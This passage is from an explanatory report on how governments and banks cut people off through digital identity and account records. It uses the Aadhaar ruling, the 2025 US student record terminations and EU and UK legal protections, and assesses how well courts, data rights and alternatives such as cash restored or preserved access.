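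The challengers had argued that fingerprint checks would shut out people who were entitled to benefits. The majority cited the ID authority's claim of 99.76 percent accuracy and refused to give up the programme over an "unproven plea of exclusion of some". A 2019 survey that Muralidharan and colleagues cite found that 330 million people regularly used Aadhaar for rations, so even a 0.24 percent failure rate could affect about 790,000 of them. The accuracy figure also covers only the biometric check. In Jharkhand, most of the losses fell on households whose ration cards were not linked to Aadhaar, and a more accurate scanner would not have helped them.

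The majority did restrict the Aadhaar requirement to benefits paid from the central government's main fund, which excluded school admission and pensions that people had earned through their work. If a child had no number, officials had to accept other documents and pay the benefit. This gave children a right to a manual override, which most adults in Jharkhand's ration shops lacked in practice.

They also struck down the part of the law that let companies demand Aadhaar under a contract. BloombergQuint's *Aadhaar* adds that banks and phone companies could no longer require it, and that the authority could keep its authentication records for only six months instead of five years. One of the five judges, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole law.

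The government brought back some private use within six months through an ordinance in March 2019, followed by an act that parliament passed that July. According to PRS Legislative Research, the act lets people prove their identity with Aadhaar voluntarily, including offline, and lets the ID authority decide which organisations may use it. A lawyer quoted in Inc42's *Does Aadhaar Amendment Bill Violate The Supreme Court's Verdict?* thought this was consistent with the ruling, since banks would offer Aadhaar only as an option and a law would now authorise them to do so. Opponents challenged the act. The Supreme Court asked the government to respond in 2019, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Ordinance*.

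The government went further in January 2025, when the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) announced that private organisations could apply to use Aadhaar authentication for services such as online shopping, travel, hotels and health care. Officials must approve each application.

Under the ruling, an Indian bank still cannot lawfully insist on a customer's Aadhaar number. But some organisations insisted anyway, and few customers will sue over a bank account. The number of places that accept Aadhaar has kept growing. Most people need a clerk who will accept another document instead, and that depends on the organisation obeying the ruling.

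### How thousands of foreign students lost their status records

None of those three rulings restored anyone's access. The best example of courts restoring access is from spring 2025, when the US government tried to end the records of thousands of foreign students. Judges ordered the first records restored within weeks.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) runs the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), a database with an entry for each foreign student in the United States. Universities use it to report who is enrolled, and the State Department calls it the definitive record of a student's status in its manual.

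Andre Watson, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, explained in court how the government had chosen the students. His testimony is in the transcript of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Patel v. Lyons* (2025):

1. Staff ran the names of just under 1.3 million students through the National Crime Information Center, a police database, and got more than 16,000 matches.
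2. They checked whether each match was really the same person. About 6,400 names were left, which they sent to the State Department in batches.
3. The State Department revoked more than 3,000 visas that were still valid. The other students' visas had already expired, which is legal for someone who is already in the country and still studying.
4. Homeland Security told the office that runs SEVIS to terminate the records.

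The matching took 10 to 20 employees, with help from contractors, two to three weeks. Watson described batch searches and spreadsheets, and nothing in his account required AI.

The police database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. Watson said his staff reviewed each match by charge and outcome. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* says it remains unclear whether this review spared anyone.

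Emails about one batch suggest that the last step involved little thought. On the afternoon of 1 April, Watson sent the State Department 735 names. The State Department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day, sorting the students into those with valid visas and those without, and asked Homeland Security to terminate the records of the second group. Fifteen minutes later, or little more than a second per student, a division chief at Homeland Security ordered staff to terminate the records of both groups.

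The government later rechecked the matches and found only 23 cases of mistaken identity, about 0.4 percent of the 6,400. The software and staff were good at identifying students, but the government wrongly treated a match as proof that a student had lost the right to stay. Under the regulations, a criminal record ends that right only if the student has been convicted of a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Akshar Patel, the plaintiff in the case, had a dismissed reckless driving charge and had already told the government about it. Another student, Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, had a shoplifting charge that was marked "DISMISSED" in the spreadsheet officials used.

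In *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites an official's estimate that the government terminated about 5,500 student records between January and early May 2025. It had terminated about six in all of 2024. The students received no warning or chance to object.

### Why the records came back within a month

ICE terminated Bushireddy's record on 4 April. Her university told her the next day, she sued on 11 April, and on 21 April a judge ordered ICE to reactivate the record. By the time the government gave in, students, universities and advocacy groups had filed more than 100 lawsuits over terminations like hers, and judges in at least 23 states had issued emergency orders, according to TIME's *Trump Abruptly Walks Back Student Visa Cancellations. Here's What We Know*. Fortune reports that a few judges refused to issue such orders because they were not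 convinced that losing status would cause irreparable harm.

On 25 April the government announced that it would reactivate the records of everyone affected, including students who had not sued. TIME notes that the announcement came hours before ICE officials were due to testify under oath. The cutoff had lasted three weeks for Bushireddy and four for the student in *Doe v. Trump*, whose record ICE had terminated on 28 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

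That is fast for a court, but it might still be too slow to defeat a threat. Bushireddy waited 17 days for her order. On the numbers used earlier, giving in became Nadia's better choice if she expected a cutoff to last longer than about that.

The students still did much better than the immigrants whom Social Security recorded as dead, who waited about two months for the agency to remove the entries and then got a new label. The universities probably made much of the difference. They check SEVIS routinely, noticed the terminations within days, and had good reasons to tell and support their students. Someone who learns at a bank that she is recorded as dead has no such institution to help her. The students' cases were also nearly identical, so a lawyer who had won one could file almost the same papers in the next.

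The government argued that the students should have used the Privacy Act, the law on the accuracy of federal records, though it acknowledged that only US citizens and permanent residents can sue under that act. The judge in Bushireddy's case let her use the Administrative Procedure Act instead, which allows courts to overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The disclosure about the first Social Security list also suggested the Privacy Act as a remedy, but most of the immigrants on that list had been in the country on parole, so they would face the same restriction. The Administrative Procedure Act looks more promising for them.

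The government's main defence was that terminating a SEVIS record did not end anyone's legal status. Its lawyer called the change a "red flag" that would prompt universities or other agencies to look into a student, and said the consequences would depend on how the school reacted. If so, ICE had left it to the schools and agencies that relied on the record to do the harm. But Homeland Security told students with this kind of termination, on its own website, to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately, and the judge in Bushireddy's case found the government's argument implausible.

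The terminations were certainly deliberate cutoffs, but it is less clear whether they were coercive. Telling thousands of people to leave looks like an attempt to make them go, but the government says it only wanted someone to check on them. No account of the purpose as direct as Schofield's has become public.

### What the students did not get back

The first reactivations did not cover the weeks between termination and reactivation, according to the law firm Fredrikson, so a student could appear to have been in the country illegally for most of April. ICE later wrote to Bushireddy that her reactivation counted from the day of the termination. But the system cannot delete a record's history, so any official who opens her file will still see that ICE terminated it.

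The judges reversed the change to one record, but the State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked. A student without a visa can stay and study, but if she leaves the country, she needs a new visa to return, and no court can review a refusal.

On 26 April, the day after the announcement, the government issued a policy allowing ICE to terminate a student's record once the State Department has revoked the visa. On 22 May a federal judge in California barred the government nationwide from undoing the reactivations, or from arresting the students while the case continued. He later narrowed the ban on arrests. He partly suspended his order that August, and an appeals court sent the case back in November so he could amend it (*W.B. v. Noem*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

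AIP found that the mass terminations had not resumed by March 2026. However, the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, mostly, it said, after encounters with the police. The government continued to revoke visas, which judges could not review, after it lost in court over the terminations.

On 18 March 2026 the judge in Bushireddy's case ruled that ICE had acted unlawfully and barred it from terminating her record for any reason not found in the law. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Struggles to Convince Judges to End Foreign Student Lawsuits* (2026) reports that within a month at least five judges had refused to dismiss other students' lawsuits, because the government had not convinced them that it would not terminate the students' records again.

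### Rights that leave people an alternative

People who can manage without a digital identity record depend less on courts to reverse a cutoff. Several European laws try to guarantee that people can live without one, though some are too new to have faced a real test.

The EU's digital identity wallet regulation, in force since May 2024, makes the wallet voluntary. Public offices, employers and companies may not disadvantage people without one, and other existing ways of proving identity must remain available. As written, this is the strongest protection yet against an optional ID gradually becoming required, as happened in India. It protects less against a deliberate cutoff, because the same government usually issues both the plastic ID card and the wallet credential and can cancel both.

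Since 2016, people who live legally in the EU have had a right to a basic bank account, even if they are asylum seekers or have no fixed address. A bank may close such an account only for reasons listed in the law, such as deliberate use for crime or two years without a transaction. But banks must still refuse customers if opening the account would break money-laundering rules, and the right does not prevent freezes. Nor would it have kept Nicolas Guillou's Visa card working, because a basic account must come with a payment card, but no rule requires that the card work without an American company.

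In the United Kingdom, a dispute over one customer led to new rules on closing accounts. In 2023 the private bank Coutts closed the accounts of the politician Nigel Farage. He used his legal right to see the bank's data on him and obtained an internal file discussing his political views. The chief executive of the bank's parent company resigned after admitting she had discussed his account with a journalist. A law firm's review later found that the closure was lawful and made mainly for commercial reasons, although the bank had also considered his public statements.

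The new British rules took effect on 28 April 2026 and apply only to contracts made from that day on. A bank that wants to close an account must give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a specific reason, except in cases such as suspected serious crime. Ninety days is long enough for most people to find another bank. However, the rules do not cover account freezes, which are more effective for coercion.

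Cash needs no account or ID. In October 2024, Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay with it in shops, while British shops may refuse it. A right to pay in cash would have helped Guillou buy groceries after he lost his card. It would not help someone whose savings were all in an account when it was frozen.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for example where a law authorises the decision, but the person must still have some protection. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the case.

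Courts have made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision, if the lender draws strongly on the score. Earlier that year, an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled in a case that drivers had brought more than two years before, after Uber deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. It found that the human involvement in most of those decisions was little more than symbolic, and it ordered Uber to explain them. The ruling is one of the closest precedents for the cutoffs discussed here, because the drivers lost their work through a change to an account.

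Reasons are useful only if people can understand them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman was entitled to an explanation of how her own data had led software to rate her a credit risk. A phone company had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month because of that rating. The scoring company could not withhold the explanation simply by calling it a trade secret. Such a right could have helped Bismillah Bee in Telangana, because an explanation that mentioned a car would have shown her what to disprove.

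Article 22 would not have prevented most of the cutoffs described in earlier sections, because people ordered them. It is better suited to cases where an agency lets an AI system suspend benefits by itself.

The EU's AI Act has prohibited social scoring since February 2025. It defines this as rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. An AI system that took away train tickets from people who criticised officials online would be illegal. Using a simple list of names to do the same would probably not violate the Act, which covers only AI. AI was not clearly involved when Zhengzhou officials turned bank depositors' health codes red, or when the US Social Security Administration recorded living immigrants as dead.

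The second set covers "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets essential public benefits and scoring people's credit. Its requirements include human oversight and logs. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, so Nadia could not have safely relied on them at the end of 2026.

### Who finds out about a cutoff

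Courts and regulators can act only after someone notices a problem, and large cutoffs are fairly easy to notice. In April 2025, universities and reporters publicized the student terminations within days, as entries collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project show. Journalists were equally quick in Zhengzhou and after the first Social Security list.

Establishing what officials had done, and why, took longer. The public learned how the government had picked the students only when a judge questioned Watson on 29 April, four days after the government had given in. Schofield's account of the phone call about "self-deportation" became public more than a year after the call. By then he had retired and had less to lose than his former colleagues. A whistleblower can supply evidence of motive that an auditor would be unlikely to find in a database, but a year is too long for people who are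 waiting for their wages.

Auditors and legislatures have mostly helped to establish how many people or accounts were cut off. Social Security's inspector general confirmed the figure of 6,231 at a senator's request, then decided not to investigate further. Canadian committees got officials to disclose how many accounts banks had frozen, but only after the freezes were over. No legislature in these cases is known to have restored an individual's access during a cutoff.

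These institutions probably wouldn't notice if an official cut off only Nadia. Farage's method might work for her, because she would have a right to see her own file even if nobody else took an interest. But she would have to know about the right, and the issuer would have to answer honestly. European law gives an organisation a month to reply, and up to three in complicated cases, so the answer could come too late to help her resist the threat. It would be more useful if agencies had to show people every change to their records without being asked.

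### When officials ignore the law

Law offers limited protection because the people most likely to abuse an identity system are often the least likely to obey a judge. Staff and lawyers at Social Security agreed that entering deaths without evidence would be illegal, but the chief information officer's staff entered them anyway. In Nicaragua, a court stripped the government's critics of their nationality. Chinese judges answer to the Party. In Russia, a man's appeal against a draft decision may succeed only after the army has sent him to his unit.

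Governments can also resist a ruling without openly defying it. In the American and Indian cases, they usually did some of what the court required and then looked for another way to get what they wanted. ICE restored the students' records, but the State Department kept their visas revoked. India's government replaced companies' right to demand Aadhaar with a right to ask for it. Partial compliance still left people better off, since a student with an active record can finish her degree even if her visa stays revoked.

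A judge can also have some influence over a cutoff even if the agency is slow to comply, because the agency needs relying services to enforce the cutoff. If a court declares that a student's record is valid, her university can let her attend classes and her employer can keep paying her, and both will have a legal defence if the government objects. This is an inference, and it assumes that universities and employers fear the courts more than they fear the agency, which would not be true in Nicaragua.

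Where courts are not independent, people have had to hope that someone powerful would find the abuse embarrassing, as happened in Zhengzhou. Depositors there had no enforceable right, so when they saw red codes again in July, they could only complain to the press and the city's hotline.

Alternatives already in use, such as cash, paper documents and several kinds of ID, are probably more reliable in such places than a right to sue. A government that wants to cut someone off has to block each of them separately, which takes time and is hard to hide. But these alternatives tend to disappear in ordinary times, so a law protecting them has to be passed well before anyone needs it.

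The table compares the safeguards by what they achieved. Several cases involved more than one safeguard, so it is not always clear which one was responsible.

| Safeguard | Case | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional ruling before enrolment | Jamaica, 2019 | Prevented a compulsory ID; a voluntary one followed | Before anyone could lose access |
| Constitutional ruling after enrolment | India, 2018 | Barred companies from demanding Aadhaar; left it compulsory for welfare; some organisations disobeyed | Six years from petition to ruling |
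| Duty to assess risks first | Kenya, 2021 and 2023 | Halted two ID projects; the second later resumed | 11 months after the first rollout order |
| Emergency court orders | US student records, 2025 | Reversed the terminations, but not the visa revocations | Three to four weeks for the students described here |
| Court order limiting data access | US Social Security, 2025 | Did not prevent the false death entries | In force more than two weeks before them |
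| Refusal by staff | Second Social Security list, 2025 | Probably delayed it; other causes possible | Within weeks |
| Press coverage, then Party discipline | Zhengzhou, 2022 | Reversed; red codes briefly returned | Hours for some codes; about a week for the inquiry |
| Court review after an emergency | Canada's account freezes, 2022 | Too late for the account holders; appeal pending | Nearly two years to the first ruling |
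| Right to see one's own data | Coutts, 2023 | Revealed the bank's discussion of a customer's views | Weeks |
| Limits on automated decisions | Uber drivers, 2023 | Won an explanation of the deactivations | More than two years after they sued |
| Notice and reasons for account closure | United Kingdom, 2026 | Too new to judge | 90 days' notice on new contracts |
| Voluntary wallet with alternatives | European Union | Untested, since few wallets exist | In force since 2024 |
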